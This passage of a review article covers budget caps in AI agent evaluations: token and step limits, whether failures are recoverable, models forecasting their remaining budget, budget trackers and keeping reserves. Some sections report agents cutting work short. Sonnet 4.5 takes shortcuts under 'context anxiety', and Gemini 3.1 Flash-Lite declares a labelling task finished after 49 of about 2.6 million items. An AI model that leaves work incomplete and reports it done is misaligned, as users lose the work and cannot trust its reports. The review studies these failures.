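By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the shorter hacking exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving.

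A flat curve can mean that a model has failed or that it has little left to gain. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve apparently flattened because the model could get no further. The much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack, which is apparently why its curve flattened.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. On each of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared individual tasks, newer models solved more tasks in at least two separate runs. On five, they also solved those tasks more consistently, and on four they used fewer tokens to do so. AISI estimates that a budget of 2.5 million tokens would let one recent model complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. A budget of 50 million would extend this to tasks of about four hours. A small cap can therefore underestimate a newer model's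 abilities more than an older one's.

### What else changed with the budget

The runs with larger budgets also had other help, so their gains can't be attributed to the extra tokens alone. The harness compacted long histories. After each submission, it also prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach, up to 999 times.

Most benchmarks end the run at the first submission. If an agent submits a wrong answer after using half of a 1-million-token budget, raising the budget to 10 million would not save the run. Under McFadyen and colleagues' rules, the agent could use the larger budget to keep working and succeed at, say, 3 million tokens.

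Submissions after the first raised the success rate by between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 14.4 points, while raising the token cap from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

In one of the two test conditions, the harness also gave the agent feedback on whether each submission was correct. Repeated submission added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback, compared with 9.3 without it. Agents in ordinary use rarely get feedback this reliable unless they can run tests or check a proof.

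The scoring is also generous, because a run counts as a success if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. The curves can therefore never fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse, so a larger budget can also turn a success into a failure.

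An agent that succeeds late may have made no serious mistake and simply had a long task. It may also have repaired an error that a smaller cap would have made final, or switched approaches. A success rate that rises with the budget shows that a smaller cap would have ended some runs too early, but not that the agents in those runs repaired anything.

Sometimes starting over helps more than running longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run of 5 million tokens found the right answer 41.7% of the time. Ten separate runs of 500,000 tokens each included at least one right answer 60.6% of the time, although someone would still have to pick it out from the others.

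### When more budget saves few runs

*Reveree* found a smaller benefit. Its agents had $3 and 30 rounds of planning to recover a secret hidden in a compiled program. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ended because the money ran out, 25% because the agent gave up, and 19% because the planning rounds ran out. The experimenters then took runs that had ended at a particular limit and retried the same challenges with that limit raised.

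| Model | Limit raised | Failures tried again | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3 to $5 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | $3 to $5 | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 30 to 50 planning rounds | 9 | 1 |

The higher limits saved eight of 66 runs, or 12%. The other runs used up the larger allowance or reached the next limit. GPT-5, for instance, reached its spending limit when given more planning rounds. Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialized for programming, usually failed because it gave up. Settings that made it persist rescued only 10–15% of those failures, and many of the others then reached the cap on rounds.

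*Reveree* concludes that these agents lack competence rather than resources. Other results support this, suggesting that few failed runs were close to finishing. On the harder set of challenges, the agent worked out what conditions a valid input had to meet in 49% of successful runs, compared with 19% of failed runs. Across all models, 85% of successes came within five minutes, while failed runs typically lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones.

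But this test only raised the budget from $3 to $5, which is less than a doubling, whereas the FrontierMath comparison covers a tenfold increase. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, found that success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If *Reveree*'s challenges followed that pattern, raising the budget to $5 would bring about three-quarters of the gain from one doubling, and raising it to $30 would bring more than three times the gain from one doubling. The low rescue rates therefore don't rule out a larger benefit from a much larger budget.

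The eight rescues may also overstate the effect of the higher limits. *Reveree* reran each failure once under the higher limits and reran none under the old limits for comparison, so some of the eight may have succeeded by luck.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests agents on turning their own abilities into cheap tools that can run at scale. The harness stopped 21 of 60 runs at 5 million tokens, and the experimenters repeated those 21 with no cutoff. Some agents then did substantially better, but many weak results had come from runs that never reached the budget.

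Raising the cap can quickly stop helping. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks with both text and images, raising the cap from 5 tool calls to 10 improved success and sharply reduced the number of runs that ended at the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 changed very little. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as agents matching evidence from different sources poorly.

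*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents whose task was to train other models, and its results suggest why extra budget stops helping. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents spent their extra tokens refining the strategy they had started with, even when the task required a different one.

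### Eight actions, or seven attempts

Some caps are so tight that an agent can reach them while working normally. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on MedAgentBench-v2, a set of tasks with simulated hospital records and a limit of eight actions. In two types of task, the search tool returns results one page at a time. GPT-5.4 reached the limit while still paging through results in 37–40% of its attempts at these tasks.

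This happened in about six or seven of the 64 runs in each test, or roughly a quarter of the model's failures. Moll and colleagues tried six methods of teaching the agent from its earlier runs, and none clearly reduced the number of these failures. The researchers didn't raise the cap, so nobody knows how many of these runs a larger budget would have saved. Some might have needed only one extra page, while others might have needed a dozen.

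In *RESKILL*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied the number of repair rounds. When a small model fails a task, it proposes explanations for the failure, edits a file of instructions to address them, and restarts the task. The table shows the share of 274 simulated household tasks that each model had solved after a given number of repair rounds.

| Repair rounds allowed | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
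|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 22.6% | 80.7% |
| 1 | 21.5% | 33.2% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 46.0% | 91.6% |
| 3 | 27.4% | 50.0% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 30.7% | 52.9% | 95.6% |
| 7 | 33.2% | 54.7% | 95.6% |

Seven rounds saved 20% of the smallest model's initial failures, 41% of the middle model's and 77% of the largest model's. The largest model stopped improving after five rounds, while the smallest was still gaining about a point per round at the end.

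The number of failed runs that a given budget can save also depends on how the agent chooses its repairs. In a crafting game, four rounds of repair raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate from 9.9% to 29.4% when it compared several possible edits against its explanations, but only to 17.5% when it wrote a single edit each round.

Like Qi and colleagues' restarts, these attempts begin in a fresh environment with a full allowance of actions, so a success in round five doesn't show that the agent could have saved its first attempt.

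### Sorting failures by what a higher cap does

These experiments suggest a way to sort failed runs. Researchers can resume a run where the harness stopped it, give it a larger budget, and see how it ends.

| Type of failure | Result under a higher cap | Likely example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off while progressing | The agent succeeds | FrontierMath runs that first succeed after 1 million tokens | A larger budget |
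| Stuck at every budget tested | The agent uses up the extra budget and still fails | Opus 4.7 runs that also fail with $5 | New information, a different approach or a stronger model |
| Stopped by another cap | The run ends at a different limit | GPT-5 runs that get more planning rounds and run out of money | Raising both limits together |

To test whether a larger budget would have saved a failed run, it is better to resume the run than to start again, because a fresh attempt may avoid the original mistake by chance. Few of the experiments above resumed their runs, so the examples show only what a larger budget would probably have done. We can't tell which of the capped MedAgentBench-v2 runs it would have saved until someone raises the limit.

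The label "stuck" should always come with a budget, because a run that fails with $5 might succeed with $30 and would then count as cut off. If a second cap stops the run, the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could do the task.

The second limit in McFadyen and colleagues' harness ended a run when the agent submitted what a judge model classed as the same answer at least three times in a row. Among failed runs with feedback, this rule ended 61% on TerminalBench and 92% on Humanity's Last Exam. Those runs still had tokens left, but an agent that repeats an answer after learning that it is wrong is probably stuck.

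In only some of the runs that were cut off while progressing did the agent run out of budget before it could recover from a mistake. In others, the agent made no serious mistake and the cap was too small for the task. To tell them apart, researchers also need to know whether the run would have fit within the original cap without the mistake. The invoice agent's run would have, because it needs 14 steps without the mistake and 53 with it, and its cap was 50.

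### Is "unrecoverable" only a name for someone's setting?

If a run fails with a cap of 50 steps but succeeds with 53, calling its mistake unrecoverable may seem to describe the harness rather than the mistake, since an evaluator could make the same mistake recoverable by raising the cap. Published caps look rather arbitrary. For SWE-Bench Pro, the highest of the usual caps is about 34 times the lowest.

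The objection is right that editing the wrong file isn't unrecoverable in itself, but Ishmam and Marino apply the word to a state and a remaining budget together, not to a mistake. The next table shows for two agents how the first fatal step depends on the cap. One keeps editing the wrong file and always needs twelve more steps to finish. The other deletes the only copy of a database that its task requires.

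| Step cap | First fatal step, wrong file | First fatal step, deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 10 |
| 60 | 49 | 10 |
| 100 | 89 | 10 |
| None | Never | 10 |

The budget cap is a choice, but once it is stated, the task and the agent's actions determine the first fatal step. Similarly, a railway chooses its timetable, but once the timetable is set, a passenger who is ten minutes from the station can't catch a train that leaves in five.

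Some limits also come from outside the evaluation, such as a television season's release date or the most a repair is worth to a customer. Knowing what would have happened without such a limit doesn't help an agent recover while working under it.

When there is no outside limit, cost can help set the budget cap. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the cap is too low for many runs to succeed, and it falls as the cap rises. Eventually it rises again because the extra budget mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult hacking tasks.

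Suppose three runs out of ten succeed after spending $2, one succeeds after spending $9, and six would never succeed. With a cap of $2, the ten runs cost $20, or $6.67 per success. With a cap of $9, they cost $69, or $17.25 per success. The higher cap saves one more run for an extra $49, $42 of which goes to the six runs that never succeed. Stopping those six early would lower the cost of saving the extra run, and Lin and colleagues show that agents can sometimes predict which runs to stop.

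The objection is a reason not to treat a failure under a small cap as evidence of what a model can't do. Whether a model could help an attacker depends on the attacker's budget, not the evaluator's. At a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which most serious attackers could afford.

### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators who call a run unrecoverable should report every limit that applied, including the number of submissions and any limit on errors, and the feedback the agent received. Many published results omit these details. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cap on turns, while 46% didn't report how many submissions each run allowed. Readers can't tell whether these evaluations had no such limits or didn't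 report them.

A single score also doesn't show whether a larger budget would have helped. AISI recommends reporting success across a range of budgets, and treats the score as a lower bound if success is still rising at the largest budget tested. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks as the budget grows.

Evaluators should also report what happened to the failed runs. For example, they might report that 60 of 100 failed runs had reached a 50-step cap. They might then add that, when given up to 50 more steps, 12 of those 60 succeeded, 38 used up the new allowance and 10 ran out of tokens. If the runs restart from the beginning, rerunning a comparison group under the old cap would show how many succeed just because they had a second try.

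For each rescued run, they should also give the total steps, tokens, minutes and dollars used by the time it succeeded, so that readers can apply their own limits.

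## Can agents tell when too little budget is left, and what should they do?

An agent has to judge partway through a run whether the rest of the task fits in its budget, whereas an evaluator can raise the cap afterward and see whether the agent would have succeeded. The agent therefore needs to know how much budget remains and how much the task still requires. It continues too long if it underestimates the remaining work and gives up too soon if it underestimates the remaining budget. Researchers have observed both errors.

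### Asking an agent for a forecast

Lin and colleagues test forecasts by replaying recorded runs. An agent first does a task with no budget, while the researchers record what each turn uses. Then, for every turn except the last, they show the same model the run up to that turn, along with a cap and the amount used so far. The model has to give a range for what the rest of the run will use, or declare the task impossible.

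Suppose an agent has used 1,000 tokens by turn 4 and later finishes after 1,800. At turn 4, the right answer is 800. A range that contains the true remainder scores:

> score = 1 − (width of the range / true remainder)

If the true remainder is 800 tokens, a forecast of 600 to 900 scores 1 − 300/800, or about 0.63. A forecast scores zero if its range misses the true remainder or is at least as wide as that remainder, such as 100 to 1,700.

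Forecasting uses none of the run's budget because the run is already over. But the agent also can't act on its forecasts, so the method measures how well the agent forecasts, not how it would use the forecasts.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. One was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. The others were questions that take several searches to answer, real software issues from SWE-bench, and the warehouse simulation, where the model had to forecast time, storage and spending together. Each model did 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

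### Optimism and late alarms

The agent that was best at a task was often not the best forecaster. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 solved the most issues (72%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at predicting which runs would succeed. GPT-5.2's predicted ranges contained the true remainder most often, though only 44% of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and forecasting, but they attach this number to different pairs of measures in different places, so it supports a weak link but not a precise figure.

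In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. In failed runs, after 60% of the budget was gone, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

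The correct answer counts as "impossible" if the recorded run failed or exceeded its cap, so the label describes what one agent did in one attempt. Suppose a Sokoban player has 1,000 tokens left and a box one push from its target, but wanders until the tokens run out. A model that calls this position feasible is right by Ishmam and Marino's definition but wrong by this label. If the box is stuck in a corner, the run is lost by both standards. The late alarms therefore show that models are poor at predicting their own failures, not that they misjudged whether a repair existed. This still matters to an operator deciding whether to keep paying for the same agent.

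A harness may not need a model for every forecast. On the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that multiplies average use per turn by the number of turns left. The models usually predicted storage better, but the rule often predicted spending about as well. The rule works there because the simulation has a fixed length, whereas in a coding run nobody knows how many turns are left.

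Training also improves forecasting, though unevenly. After training on examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, classified Sokoban positions as feasible or impossible with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Lin and colleagues think this gain came mainly from learning the answer format. After further training by reinforcement learning, the model's predicted ranges contained the true remainder 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Training on very wide ranges raised this to about 90% or more, but the midpoints were then typically off by about 170%. Models trained in one environment kept only 17–36% of their score in another.

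### What early stopping saves

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each recorded run at the model's first "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% |

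The rule would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some alarms came in runs that went on to succeed. The savings do not account for the resources used to request a forecast after every turn.

The savings also depend heavily on the task. On the search questions, most models saved almost nothing because the runs were too short. On SWE-bench, the savings ranged from 7% to 51%, with no false alarms in 512 checks per model. The largest savings, up to 91%, came from the warehouse task, where the researchers set targets and caps after recording the runs so that half of them would fail.

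False alarms were also most common there. GPT-5.2 raised 176 in 1,279 checks, which the paper reports as a rate of 13.8%. But half of those checks were on failed runs, where a false alarm is impossible. Among the roughly 640 checks on successful runs, the rate was about 28%.

Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost a dollar each, 40 fail, and stopping early saves half the money spent on failures but loses three successes. The operator saves $20, which is a loss if each success is worth more than about $7. But the $20 could also pay for 20 new attempts at the unsolved tasks, and if more than three of these succeed, the operator gets more successes for the same money.

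### Does it help to show the agent its budget?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested Budget Tracker, a simple addition to the harness that inserts a line after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. They compared the same agents with and without it on BrowseComp (hard web-search questions), retail tasks from τ²-bench, and SWE-bench Verified.

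| Task and model | Cap on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| τ²-bench retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| τ²-bench retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
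| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The largest gain came on the software issues under the tighter cap of 50 calls. Raising the cap to 60 without the tracker gave a success rate of 53.2%, so the tracker helped slightly more than ten extra calls did. Under the cap of 50, the agent averaged about 46 calls with or without the tracker, so it must have used those calls differently. It may have submitted more fixes before reaching the cap, but the results don't separate this from better choices earlier in the run.

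The gains can't all be credited to the counter, because the tracker also includes spending advice, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the two separately. For search tasks, the advice is to try three to five varied searches at once when more than 70% of the budget is left, to make one focused search when 10% to 30% is left, and to make only essential calls below 10%.

On BrowseComp, agents often used too little of their budget. With 100 calls available per tool, the agent without the tracker averaged about 14 searches and opened between one and two pages. It usually stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, so a larger cap could help little.

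In *Agent in a Bottle*, by contrast, some agents ran out of budget even though they could check their remaining tokens and time at any point. The agents had to label millions of items, and their instructions warned that the harness would end the run at either limit. Eight of the 60 runs used up their five million tokens without delivering the required file, including four by GPT 5.6 Sol. In one GPT 5.6 Sol run, a summary of the model's reasoning mentions keeping an eye on the budget. The model then launched a script that labeled thousands of samples through separate model calls, and the budget soon ran out.

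Budget Tracker shows the agent its remaining budget after every result, whereas these agents had to look it up, which may explain part of the difference. But a single command in *Agent in a Bottle* could also use a large share of the budget before the agent saw another result. Knowing the remaining budget before running such a command helps only if the agent also estimates how much the command will use or sets a limit on it.

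A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the opposite mistake. It opened a file with about 2.6 million items, saw the first 49 lines, and ignored a notice that the output was incomplete. It labeled 49 items and declared the task finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

### Giving up with budget to spare

Some models cut their work short because they estimate that little context remains. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it judged its context window to be nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained and gave its wrong estimates very precisely.

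A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent it, so Cognition added another at the end. As a different workaround, the engineers enabled a one-million-token context window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it was responding to the larger limit, which it never came near.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* confirms that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as its context limit approached. Anthropic found that compaction alone didn't solve the problem, since the same agent carries on from a summary, so it started a fresh agent with an empty context and a written handoff of the state and next steps. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a commentary on this work, the behavior was less severe in Opus 4.5, so one continuous session with compaction was enough. But newer agents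 can still give up early. For example, the robot run ended for lack of time with about 28 minutes left.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up early on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. The models had to write out the moves without tools, and the researchers chose puzzle sizes whose solutions fit within the models' limits. The share of failures in which a model gave up because it thought the solution would be too long ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was 11% for Sonnet 4.5, so Cognition's experience with that model may depend on long sessions with tools.

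Responses that expressed this worry were 15 percentage points less accurate than others from the same model on puzzles of the same size. In these responses, the models overestimated their token use by about 24%, while in the others they underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimates help cause models to give up, but they asked for the estimates only after each response had ended, which weakens the evidence. A model that gave up after a few lines may have estimated the length of the full solution, which would count as an overestimate because it had used only a few tokens.

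Training can reduce the behavior. Training a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning expressed no such worry cut the share of responses with the worry from 28% to 12% on five-disk puzzles, a size it hadn't trained on. In the main comparison, accuracy at that size rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Training the same model on all correct solutions, including those with the worry, lowered its accuracy to 46.7%.

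Lin and colleagues' models were too optimistic about the work ahead. That was the only thing they could be wrong about, because they were told the cap and their exact usage. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much budget it had left. A displayed counter can correct that error, but the agent still has to estimate what the task requires.

### Repair, restart, deliver, ask or stop

An agent that discovers an error can repair it, restart the task, deliver what it has, ask for a larger budget, or stop. The best choice depends on the chance of success, the cost, and what the agent can still deliver if the attempt fails. For a repair or a restart:

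> expected value = chance of success × value of the finished task + chance of failure × value of what the agent can still deliver − cost of the attempt

Suppose a working fix for the invoice program is worth 100 points to the user, an accurate report of the fault is worth 30, and each step subtracts one point. The repair takes 12 steps. A fresh start takes 14 and works 60% of the time, assuming the harness restores the files without using any of the agent's steps. Reporting the fault now takes two steps, one to restore the leftover copy and one to write the report. After a failed attempt, the report takes one more step, if the agent has one left.

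| Steps left | Chance that the repair works | Repair | Restart | Report now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 74 | 58 | 28 |
| 30 | 20% | 31 | 58 | 28 |
| 13 | 20% | 31 | Does not fit | 28 |
| 12 | 20% | 8 | Does not fit | 28 |
| 9 | Does not fit | – | Does not fit | 28 |

With 30 steps left, the agent should repair the fault if it will probably succeed, and restart if its earlier work makes success unlikely. In Shen and colleagues' Matplotlib run, going back made sense because the agent sometimes succeeded from just before the misleading search but never from just after it.

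With nine steps left at step 41, the invoice agent should either restore the copy and tell the user which file contains the fault, or ask for more steps. If the user grants enough steps for a repair that works 80% of the time, the expected value rises from 28 to 74 points. The agent should ask when the chance of a yes, multiplied by this 46-point gain, exceeds the points lost by asking. If asking uses one step, even a 3% chance is enough. If asking interrupts someone and loses 20 points, the chance has to be at least 44%. Lin and colleagues say forecasts could be used to request more resources, but the only policy they test is stopping.

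Stopping without delivering anything is best when partial work has no value and success is too unlikely to justify continuing. In the example, a repair with a 10% chance of success would earn ten points on average but use up twelve. Partial work can even do harm, as when a half-converted database no longer works with either the old or the new program. The agent then needs to reserve enough steps to undo its changes before it stops.

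A benchmark that gives no credit for unused steps effectively doesn't penalize extra attempts, so an agent should try even an unlikely repair as long as it can still submit afterward. An agent that spends a customer's money on the same task should often stop sooner, much as a planner with a penalty for failure gives up once continuing would be worse than taking the penalty.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to single tool calls. The agent makes a call only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, and under a limited budget it makes the calls with the largest gains. The models tested often misjudged both when they needed a tool and when it would help. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it decided for itself whether to search the web, the same as with no searches. The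 best choices in hindsight would have scored 0.94 with searches on only 39% of the questions.

Small classifiers applied to the models' internal activity generally predicted the need for a tool better than the models did, but they didn't reliably predict whether the tool would help. This suggests that an agent may be able to detect an error more easily than it can estimate the chance that a particular repair will fix it.

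### Does a budget-aware choice work better?

Liu and colleagues built this kind of choice into a second system, BATS, for web search. When the agent proposes an answer, the system uses a separate prompt to check the answer against each requirement of the question and to assess the remaining budget. If the answer fails, the system continues with the same plan when that plan is sound and enough calls remain to correct the answer. It starts a new attempt if the plan has a basic flaw or too few calls remain for another correction. The new attempt begins with a summary of what the agent found and why it failed.

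With 100 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions using BATS and 12.6% as a plain agent. But BATS averaged about 87 searches, against 14 for the plain agent, and cost about 11 times as much per question. It is fairer to compare BATS with a majority vote over independent attempts. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, BATS scored just over 37% at about 23 cents per question, while majority voting cost more than 50 cents per question for a similar score.

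Checking answers and making further attempts both helped BATS on BrowseComp. It scored 15.4% without the check and 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed. Using the leftover budget for further attempts raised the score to 24.6%, so it wasn't always best to stop once an answer had passed.

Much of the gain over a plain agent from diagnosing errors during a run may come from the extra computation this uses rather than from the diagnosis itself. When Kadu and Krishnan tested Qwen-3-8B, a tree-search method with the same amount of computation came within 2.7 percentage points of their diagnosis method.

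### Keeping a reserve

In the invoice example, a repair with a 20% chance of success is worth 31 points when 13 steps are left but only 8 points when 12 are left, because the thirteenth step lets the agent report the fault if the repair fails. An agent should therefore set aside the steps it needs for delivery before deciding whether it has enough left for a repair. Some of *SWE-Master*'s capped runs failed because the agent had a working fix but had not reserved the steps to submit it.

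The loss from a cutoff can be large. In *Agent in a Bottle*, GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 0.500 on a task that involved detecting AI-written text, the same score as delivering nothing. When the experimenters repeated its capped runs without the cutoff, its average rose to 0.800.

The agent could have protected itself by saving a crude but complete set of answers early and replacing it whenever it had a better one. BATS has a similar safeguard. If no answer passes its check before the budget runs out, it submits the last one it proposed.

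A simple method that always produces a result can beat a more ambitious one. *Agent in a Bottle* compared the agents with a fixed script that used the same budget of five million tokens to get labels from a cheap model, then trained two small models on those labels. The better of the two beat 31 of the 60 agent runs.

An agent needs to reserve more budget for checking its work than for submitting it, because a test that finds a fault helps only if the agent can still fix it. Suppose a test takes one step, a repair takes five (the median that Zhao and colleagues found for successful recoveries) and submission takes one. With a 50-step cap, the agent has to run the test by step 44, or earlier to leave room for a longer repair.

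An agent can also reserve too much of its budget. If it stops work at step 30 of 50 to be safe, it gives up 20 steps that might have completed a repair. Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early had a similar effect. Cognition found that in some sessions the model spent more tokens on summaries of its work than on the problem.

### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

A safe copy of the partial work makes a risky repair more attractive. In the invoice example, when a failed repair would leave the agent with nothing to deliver, attempting the repair is better than reporting immediately only if its chance of success exceeds 40%. If the agent can still deliver the report after a failure, the threshold falls to about 15%. Saving the report first would take one step, which is worthwhile unless the repair is almost certain to work or the agent can't spare that step.

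Copies protect files, but a mistaken idea can also persist in the agent's history. Starting a fresh context removes it, but can also lose task requirements if the handoff doesn't include everything the new agent needs. When Cognition tried replacing its own system for summarizing the history with notes that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for itself, performance fell, partly because the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details.

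For web search, much of the agent's history was unnecessary. BATS discards the results of earlier tool calls and keeps its reasoning and a list of completed and failed steps. A version that kept every result scored about the same on BrowseComp (24.3% against 24.6%) but read more than twice as many tokens from the cache. If the agent needs a discarded result, it can usually fetch it again with another call.
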